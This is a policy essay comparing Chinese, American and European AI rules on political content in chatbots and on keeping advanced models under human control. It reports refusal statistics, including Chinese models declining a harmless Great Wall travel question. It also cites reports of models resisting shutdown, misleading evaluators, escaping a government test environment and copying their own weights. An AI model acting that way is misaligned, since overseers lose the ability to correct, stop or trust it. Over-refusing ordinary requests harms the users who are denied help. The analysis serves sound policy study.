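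Similar limits apply to training data. A provider must sample each source before collecting from it, and reject any source with more than 5 per cent "illegal and unhealthy" content, a phrase that covers 29 of the 31 risks. Assessors then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must pass. Providers may use foreign data if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

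Stu Woo of the Wall Street Journal calls this a 2,000-question ideological test and reports that specialised agencies now help companies pass it. On paper, ideology is a smaller part of the test, which must include at least 400 questions from the socialist values group, some of them about obscenity or terrorism, and at least 450 on discrimination. However, officials need not give every subject equal weight. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy and discrimination as supplementary concerns. The known details of the filing process support this view.

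### How Ernie Bot reached the public

Baidu, China's main search company and the maker of the chatbot Ernie Bot, helped to draft the standard, along with DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business and a research institute of the police ministry. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, pieced together the filing process in 2024 from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers.

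The process starts with an ordinary algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. Baidu has two for its ERNIE model, one as a "service provider" for its consumer app and website and another as "technology support" for the products it sells to businesses.

Public chatbots then face a harder procedure. The company submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives the CAC's provincial office test accounts so that officials or their contractors can question the model before launch. If the testers dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. The CAC does not publish its questions, but all the insiders Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content would be the main concern.

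Ernie Bot and DeepSeek both appear on the CAC's list of filed services, which had 346 entries by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The list had grown to 796 by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Each service must show users its model's name and filing number.

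The CAC keeps checking models after launch. Its 2025 campaign against AI misuse covered models as well as fake videos. According to the CAC's account of the results in Beijing, quoted in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the AI company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies, including the software firm 360, had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

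Specialists disagree about whether registration amounts to a licence. Bit Wise cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only register their assessments. It also cites Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators made registration work like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. For public chatbots, Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan's view, since the CAC tests models before launch and can keep them offline. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it adjusts its model and tries again, though some may repeat this process for a long time.

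### Training data and value alignment

TC260, the committee behind the standard, discusses the problem more generally in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September. The framework is guidance, not law, and much of it concerns other dangers, including loss of human control. According to one passage, false or biased training data impairs a model's value alignment (*jiazhiguan duiqi*), which makes its output less accurate and less credible, and may even lead it to produce illegal information. According to another, a model with too little safety alignment in training will fail to internalise safety rules.

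The framework thus treats illegal output as the extreme result of failed value alignment. Chinese law prohibits much political speech, so a model that criticised one-party rule would count as badly aligned, as would one that invented medical facts or repeated prejudices about women. An engineer in London could accept the whole passage and still disagree about which outputs should be illegal.

Research outside China supports the idea that training data can carry political values into a model. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that found more than three million Chinese-language documents with material from state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open dataset used to train language models. Five American models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 per cent. A model that can complete a slogan does not necessarily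 favour it in its answers, so these rates are stronger evidence that the models were exposed to the material than that it changed their views. But they suggest that a government with control over its press can affect what foreign models learn without regulating them.

The framework also criticizes the makers of closed models for designing their safety mechanisms alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. American officials have begun to ask vendors about the same mechanisms, but they are looking for a different political bias.

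### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, restated them in its guidance, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025):

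- **Truth-seeking**: models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality**: models must be nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

The principles are written neutrally, but the order is aimed at a particular ideology. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), it bars agencies from buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas", including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The stated reason, according to the government technology site MeriTalk, is that DEI leads to the suppression or distortion of facts. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, described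 DEI as the main target.

The guidance has a different tone. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compares it to the government's terms for high-risk contracts and notes that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title. Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, materials that help people use it properly, and a way for users to report biased answers.

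An agency may also ask what standing instructions the developer has given the model, which outputs its filters block, and how it scored on tests of political bias. It may ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. Developers would then have to disclose those changes, whether a Chinese company made them to satisfy the CAC or an American company made them to satisfy the EU.

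OMB sets no pass mark and provides no list of questions or forbidden statements. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages the agencies that run them to follow the guidance where practicable. Models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences need only a check before use. The guidance does not govern private use of AI.

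Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to rewrite their purchasing policies. The guidance is still in force and, according to Digital Policy Alert, expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

The order's narrow reach is weak evidence that the administration cares only about what federal employees read. A president doesn't need Congress's approval to tell agencies what to buy, but a rule about what private chatbots may tell the public would probably need a statute, and courts would test it against the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

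### Limits without a list of opinions in the EU

EU law does not require a chatbot to promote a political doctrine. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive information without interference by public authorities. Any restriction must have a basis in law and be proportionate.

Most restrictions come from laws older than chatbots. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to criminalise public incitement to racial hatred and some forms of genocide denial, and Germany and France both punish Holocaust denial. The Digital Services Act relies on other EU and national law to define illegal content, and requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights, elections and public debate. It fits chatbots imperfectly because it was designed mainly for companies that carry other people's words. The AI Act prohibits some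 manipulative techniques and requires makers of the most capable models to assess risks that include harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole".

These are official values too, and a model that denied the Holocaust could cause its provider legal trouble in Germany that it would not face in the United States. But they mostly protect particular people and groups, whereas much of China's list protects the state and the socialist system. The boundary is not always clear, because harm to "society as a whole" is vague enough that a determined regulator might use it to press a company about lawful speech. The regulator would, however, have to respect freedom of expression as a fundamental right.

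### What the answers show

Pan and Xu tested how much Chinese and foreign models differ in practice. They took 145 questions about Chinese politics from three sources: events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They put each question to four Chinese and five American models, generally 100 times in separate conversations. Most of the models dated from 2023, and they added DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025.

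When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate in about 22 per cent of cases, compared with about 8 per cent for Baichuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

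Pan and Xu checked whether Chinese models refuse more because they learned from censored Chinese text or because they are less capable. If the training text were the whole cause, the models should refuse mainly when people write in Chinese. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If lower capability were the cause, the Chinese models should also have done badly on the 30 less sensitive questions, but the gap between Chinese and American models was considerably smaller on those questions.

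Release dates also suggest that regulation plays a part. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the Chinese models released afterwards. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, summarises the study as finding refusal rates of 30 to 60 per cent in Chinese models, a range that excludes ChatGLM. But one early model can't establish that the Measures caused the change, and Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its openness. Their study shows a strong association between refusals and a model's development in China, and regulation is the most plausible main reason for it.

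Some of the refusals are probably mistakes even from the regulator's point of view. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. The current standard would count such a refusal against the model, and its 5 per cent limit may have made these refusals less common since. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes compliance with China's strict censorship standards as a unique and complex challenge for chatbot services. A company that faces penalties for a forbidden answer has good reason to have its chatbot refuse when in doubt.

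The American government has run its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, including for malign foreign influence. In September 2025 CAISI reported that three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. The underlying rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

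In its next test, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. Spanish and Arabic scores were lower still. The standard requires providers to test every language their service supports, so one might expect a smaller gap between languages. Moonshot may have concentrated on Chinese, the language that matters most to the CAC, or the model may have absorbed more of the Party's views from Chinese text. These scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's earlier ones because CAISI used a larger set of questions.

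CAISI's findings agree with those of Pan and Xu, but the centre is not a neutral observer. When it published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary used them to declare that "American AI dominates". The test also measured agreement only with the Chinese government's talking points, so a model that repeated Washington's would have scored well. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost and gave no figures for state narratives. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that the centre tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then sat for months while officials hesitated. Political decisions have therefore affected which results the public sees.

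The Interim Measures apply only to services for the mainland public, but they also affect chatbot answers outside the mainland. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three Chinese chatbots were asked questions in simplified Chinese through accounts set to New York. All three followed Beijing's official line on the political system and territorial claims.

Researchers disagree about how much of this survives when foreign developers build on Chinese models. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers struggled to remove the Party's "information guidance", its policy of steering public opinion. It warns that under the AI Act, Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives without knowing where a chatbot's model came from. In contrast, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti,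 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it said that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Distillation usually trains one model on another's answers, so the new model may gain DeepSeek's skill at mathematics without being trained on its answers about Xinjiang. A developer who adapts the original model instead starts with everything it has learned.

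### Whether the American and Chinese rules are the same kind of thing

The Chinese and American rules have several things in common. Both governments say they want accuracy and objectivity. China's Measures require providers to improve the truth, accuracy and objectivity of training data, in words close to the American truth-seeking principle. Both sets of rules cover how a developer builds its model as well as the chatbot's answers, and both give users a way to complain. Their key terms are also vague, so a developer has to guess what an official will regard as harm to the nation's image or as an ideological dogma.

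They differ in how much power they give the government over what the public can read.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI services for the mainland public | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| Who defines the value | The Communist Party and the CAC | The president, with each agency judging its own purchases |
| Test | 31 risks, with pass marks | Vendors' documents and users' reports |
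| Penalty | Correction, suspension or prosecution | Loss of the contract |
| Court review | Possible for individual decisions, but not for the rules themselves | Possible for contract disputes and constitutional claims |

A developer that fails the American test loses a large customer but can still sell the same model to everyone else, whereas one that fails the Chinese test can't lawfully offer a public chatbot in China. The American order could still influence what the public reads if companies found it cheaper to adjust one model for all customers than to maintain a separate version for the government. OMB's guidance makes this less likely because it allows settings that change how a model answers one customer without retraining the model.

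Companies in the two countries also have different chances of winning a legal challenge. Chinese law lets a company sue over a specific official decision, but courts cannot hear a direct challenge to ministry rules such as the Interim Measures. If the CAC keeps sending a company's model back for more training, the company may have no formal refusal to contest. An American vendor can dispute the termination of its contract before a board or a federal court, and can argue that the government is punishing it for protected speech. It might lose, since the government has wide freedom to choose what it buys. A later president can also revoke the order without consulting anyone.

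The two governments also disagree about discrimination. China's standard lists nine kinds of discriminatory content and requires providers to test for all of them. On paper, that puts it closer to the EU's concern with biased systems than to Trump's order, which treats some efforts to correct for bias as a source of bias. American civil rights law still prohibits discrimination, so the dispute is partly about whether developers should adjust a model's answers to prevent it.

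The American rules make an exception for disclosure. This is their most important difference from the Chinese rules, and calling both censorship would hide it. Under OMB's guidance, a developer may build in a partisan judgement if users can readily see it. A Chinese provider could not make an answer that questioned one-party rule acceptable by labelling it as opinion. The American rule is at least consistent with a government that wants to know about a model's slant before deciding whether to buy it, whereas the Chinese rule is meant to keep certain views from the public.

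## Keeping advanced AI under human control

China's content tests and the American procurement terms both rely on developers being able to correct a model that gives the wrong answers. Officials in several countries now also plan for models that resist correction. Since 2024, the EU's code of practice, legislation in California and New York, and documents from China's standards committee TC260 have all addressed the loss of human control over AI. They describe the danger in similar words but place very different demands on developers.

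### Three versions of China's framework

China's fullest official account of the danger is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued each September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Two weeks before the first version, Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

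TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) contained China's first explicit scenario of AI seeking power. The committee would not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This was an extreme case in a list that also covered biased training data and students who rely too heavily on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration that set out goals and principles but left the details for later.

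Version 2.0, released a year later, describes a more sudden scenario. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes the committee in English as warning of unexpected "leaps" in intelligence that could leave AI "vying with humanity for control". The committee had mostly described the danger in 2024, but in 2025 it began to tell engineers what to build against it. It made preventing loss of control a governing principle and added an appendix on trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer report that the appendix calls for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control".

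Version 3.0, from September 2026, treats part of the danger as already present. In the preface, TC260 says AI is starting to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then does the same. It calls for vigilance over whether the pace and direction of progress will exceed what humans can predict and control. The new version also lists unexpected behaviour among the inherent faults of models, alongside invented facts and unreliable safety mechanisms. It cites industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, misled their evaluators or broke out of test environments. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety test results harder to trust.

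Whatever they think about the risk of losing control of AI, Chinese content regulators have their own reason to share safety researchers' concern about models that recognise a test and behave differently during it. The regulators rely on testing to control what chatbots say, and such a model could pass without complying in ordinary use.

### Guidance without penalties

None of this is binding, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says regulators can use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they supervise companies, in an interview on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (*人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

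TC260 also puts innovation first. The principles open by saying that development and safety deserve equal weight, then call innovative development of AI the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*) and the prevention of risk the starting point and the goal. These statements can't all hold when development and safety conflict, and TC260 has used the same formula since version 1.0 without settling which should give way. The more concrete passages support both aims. Regulators should use sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies may make mistakes, but they should act promptly on risks to the public's rights, national security or human survival.

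Chinese companies are pursuing the kind of research described as a concern in the preface. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The framework is not law, so it cannot stop either company from pursuing this research.

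China has issued more specific instructions for AI agents, which carry out tasks with much less supervision than chatbots. According to The Straits Times, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines in May 2026 telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning and algorithm manipulation, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. Anthropic has advocated putting independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed this, though its standards let developers commission outside assessments.

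China's binding rules have a gap on loss of control. The Interim Measures exempt models that aren't offered to the mainland public. This exemption fits a concern about public opinion much better than a concern about loss of control, because developers run their strongest models in-house before anyone else sees them. TC260 has safety guidelines for research and development, but they are part of the non-binding framework.

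If binding duties are the best guide to a government's goals, China still cares more about regulating content than about keeping AI under human control. In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer similarly expected content to remain a leading concern, and judged that China gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice. This could change. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

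### Xi Jinping's speech and the *Qiushi* essay

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

Other Chinese texts soon repeated the passage almost word for word. TC260 put it into Framework 3.0 under the principle on preventing loss of control, and it appears in two articles from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, and its website. Because these three texts echo the first, their agreement doesn't show that each institution studied the risk and came to the same conclusion. It does show that human control has become part of the official line, since Chinese institutions rarely ignore wording that the top leader has used.

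The first of the two articles, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (钟言, 2026), appeared on the journal's website a week after the speech, in response to a security incident at OpenAI. It cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent, and the researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. It reports that more and more people regard the risk as real.

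The article then blames the incident on American policy, which it says follows the market and pays too little attention to safety. It also claims that European rules are so strict that they hinder innovation. It thus uses loss of control to argue for China's own approach. The argument is weak because Chinese models have the same problem. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a British government testing environment.

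The second article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026), in the journal's 16 November issue, went further. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, though some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst".

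People generally treat articles in *Qiushi* as political guidelines for the Party, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026). But jacquesthibs reports that some may read the *Qiushi* essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and points out that it doesn't call for slower development.

The rest of the essay supports reading it cautiously, as better evidence of what a Party journal is now allowed to say about the danger than of what the government will do about it. The warning takes up one sentence in a passage that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The remedies mostly restate Xi's July speech, and none applies specifically to the most advanced models. If the Party had changed its policy on those models, one would expect at least one proposal about them. The author wants each country to choose its own form of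 regulation, and wants international cooperation to start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

Two months earlier, Chinese officials had rejected US calls to slow AI development, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026).

### Whether China's framework is written for foreigners

China might be making these warnings about extinction for diplomatic reasons. A country that wants a leading role in writing international rules has good reason to sound responsible, particularly in documents that commit it to nothing. TC260 presented the first framework as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments, international organisations and companies. Each version has come with an official English text, which in version 3.0 takes up more pages than the Chinese.

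Sheehan and Singer considered this possibility for version 2.0 and judged the document to be mainly domestic. One of their main reasons is that within four months of version 1.0's release, TC260 had drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-made content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. The other main reason is that the CAC released version 2.0 during its annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, although the UN General Assembly met the following week. China used the UN meetings to present a different document, about spreading AI through the economy.

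Much of this also applies to version 3.0. TC260 prepared it with Chinese research institutes and companies and released it at the opening of the same cybersecurity week, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on 新华网, the state news agency's website. The ceremony took place in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). A provincial capital is an unlikely place to deliver a message to foreign governments.

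Even so, the drafters had foreigners partly in mind. They promote the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in 2026 with Beijing's backing. They also complain about Washington by listing export controls by "individual countries" on chips and software among the safety risks of AI.

Sheehan and Singer's evidence is stronger for the framework as a whole than for its passages on loss of control. The framework could be a working plan for Chinese engineers in most of its chapters and still contain a few paragraphs meant for foreign readers. The standards they cite as already in effect concern labels, which China wanted anyway. The May 2026 guidelines on agents are better evidence that the concern with control is sincere, because they turn it into instructions for Chinese developers, which officials would have had little reason to write for an audience abroad.

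### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible sources include deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to having its goals changed. The chapter covers severe risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the work on it for nine months.

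Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires every maker of a model with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable general-purpose models, to assess and reduce such risks. These companies must show that they comply, either by signing the code or by other means.

Signatories to the code must always examine loss of control, along with three other risks. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and they may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if the risk stays within that limit. Each company sets its own limit, which weakens the commitment considerably, but the code still commits it to stopping under some conditions.

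Signatories must also report serious incidents to the authorities within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, and the code expressly includes cases where a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to somewhere outside the company's control.

The Act's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

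### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, treats loss of control as one possible source of "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of event. These include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and a model committing a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.

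California's law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks. The framework must cover models used only in-house, including the risk that such a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from in-house use, normally every three months. For in-house models, California's law fits the danger better than China's Interim Measures do.

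Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

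SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require developers to keep their models under control, or to stop if they can't.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 listed its own safety incidents, beginning with a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". That wording describes many harmless actions by agents, but an incident counted only if it also showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the amended act largely adopts that law's definitions, including the one about evading control. New York sets a stricter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Fines can reach $1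 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

### The federal government

No federal statute requires American companies to keep their models under human control. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage AI and not rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A few days later, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming and said the people behind them wanted to stop American progress while the country was leading China (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*).

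On 29 September Trump signed an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the order gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, as part of an attempt to bring the states' rules under federal oversight. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

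On the same day, the White House announced the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, a voluntary safety agreement with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. By 20 November, Trump was talking about "joint guardrails" with China. Neither the agreement nor the remark creates a legal duty, so as of December 2026 the federal position on loss of control consists of voluntary commitments. Trump has also publicly mocked the concern.

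The United States and China differ less in their laws on human control of AI than in their leaders' statements about it. China's leader has endorsed human control of AI and the American president has ridiculed those who want to slow AI down, but neither national government legally requires developers of frontier models to prevent loss of control.

### Comparing the definitions

| Text | What counts as loss of control | Whose control | Harm required |
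|---|---|---|---|
| China's Framework 2.0 | AI "vying with humanity for control" after gaining resources and power | Humanity's | None, but the scenario is extreme |
| China's Framework 3.0 | A model that breaks rules, takes access without permission, deceives testers or refuses users' instructions | Users' and testers' | None |
| EU code of practice | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Humans' | None |
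| SB 53, catastrophic risk | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | The developer's or user's | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53, critical incident | "loss of control of a frontier model" | Not specified | Death or bodily injury |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Largely follows SB 53 | The developer's or user's | Largely follows SB 53 |

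The Chinese and European texts describe very similar ways that control over AI might be lost. Both mention models that copy themselves, improve themselves, deceive people and seek power. This suggests that officials in Beijing and Brussels are talking about the same danger, even though the terms AI *anquan* and AI safety don't always mean the same thing. It doesn't show that they discovered the danger independently, because these ideas come from the same international research literature.

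The Chinese account overlaps with the European one, and there is some evidence that it has also moved towards it. The 2024 and 2025 scenarios included an AI that becomes self-aware, for which the EU and California have no equivalent. A system that pursues a goal may resist being switched off even without self-awareness, because it can't finish its task once it is off. In 3.0, TC260 gives much the same explanation, describing models that break rules to complete a task.

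The definitions differ most in how much harm they require. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reviewed existing definitions and proposed three degrees of loss of control, which it calls deviation, bounded and strict. They range from limited departures from what people intended to a loss of control that people can't reverse. China's 2025 scenario is close to the strict end, while much of the behaviour in 3.0 is deviation. SB 53's catastrophic risk falls mostly in between. The EU's definition could cover all three, because it concerns what people can still do, not the damage the model has done.

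How a law defines loss of control affects which incidents companies must report. If an agent ignored an order to stop and ran for two days on a company's servers without harming anyone, it would meet the EU's definition because people could not reliably shut it down. It would also fit TC260's description of a model that refuses instructions. In California it would not be a critical incident unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. A high threshold spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but the government may learn of a dangerous tendency only after someone has been hurt.

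### Who has to stay in control

The term "human control" leaves open which humans are in control. China's guidelines on agents give the final decision to the user, but the user's authority has limits. TC260 treats the refusal of users' instructions as a fault, but it can't mean every refusal, because the national content standard requires chatbots to refuse forbidden questions. American and European developers also limit users' control by training models to refuse some requests, such as help with making weapons.

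SB 53 names both the developer and the user without ranking them, but its rule on deception protects only the developer. This makes sense as engineering, since the developer is usually the only one who can retrain a model or shut it down everywhere. It also means that a model faithfully carrying out its developer's harmful plan has not escaped control in the law's sense.

None of these texts gives the public direct control. Californians can read the companies' published frameworks, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but it gives state officials no power to take a model off the market. In the EU, the Commission can act for the public by having a model withdrawn, and the CAC has a comparable power over public chatbots in China. In this respect the EU is closer to China than to California, although a company has a much better chance of challenging the Commission in court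 than of challenging the CAC.

For China, Sheehan and Singer suggest a more political answer. They say one of the Party's fears is that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". This is their inference, and the framework's principle on loss of control mentions humans but not the Party. Other writers make similar claims about Chinese policy in general. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) finds that the global governance model China promotes puts sovereignty and state control first and gives little attention to anyone outside government.

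Chinese officials and experts give this view some support. According to Jiang, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that Framework 2.0 protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six principal risks from AI, which according to Rao included a threat to the security of the political regime. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, concludes that Beijing has a more immediate fear of people using AI to tear society apart than of rogue AI.

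The "therefore" in Sheehan and Singer's phrase is correct, but it applies to every government. A working shutdown switch protects the White House and the European Commission as much as the Party, so requiring one doesn't show whether a government wants to protect humanity or the regime. A political motive also doesn't make concern about losing control of AI less sincere. The Party has an unusually strong reason to fear AI it might not control, because it has spent decades making sure that nothing in China escapes its authority.

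The motives would lead to different rules only where someone other than the government controls a model. A private company might have a model that obeys it perfectly and that no official can inspect. A government concerned only about runaway AI could tolerate that, but one concerned about its own authority could not. Chen's essay is about a danger from models that others control. He warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could threaten China's critical information infrastructure. They could do so while obeying their operators, which neither the EU's code nor SB 53 would count as loss of control.

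## Keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers

Chen warned about misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Keeping the system under human control does not prevent this.

Governments' statements about AI are most alike on terrorism. TC260's Framework 2.0, as quoted by China Daily, warns that extremists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and even to make and use them. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP.

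Chinese and Western scientists also share this concern. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports on a statement they signed in London in April 2026, in which they warned that groups with little technical skill might master some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

That month Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Next Web reports that in one assessment, Mythos wrote working attack code on the first attempt more than 83 per cent of the time.

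### Four texts and whom they bind

| Text | Dangers it names | What it asks of developers | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
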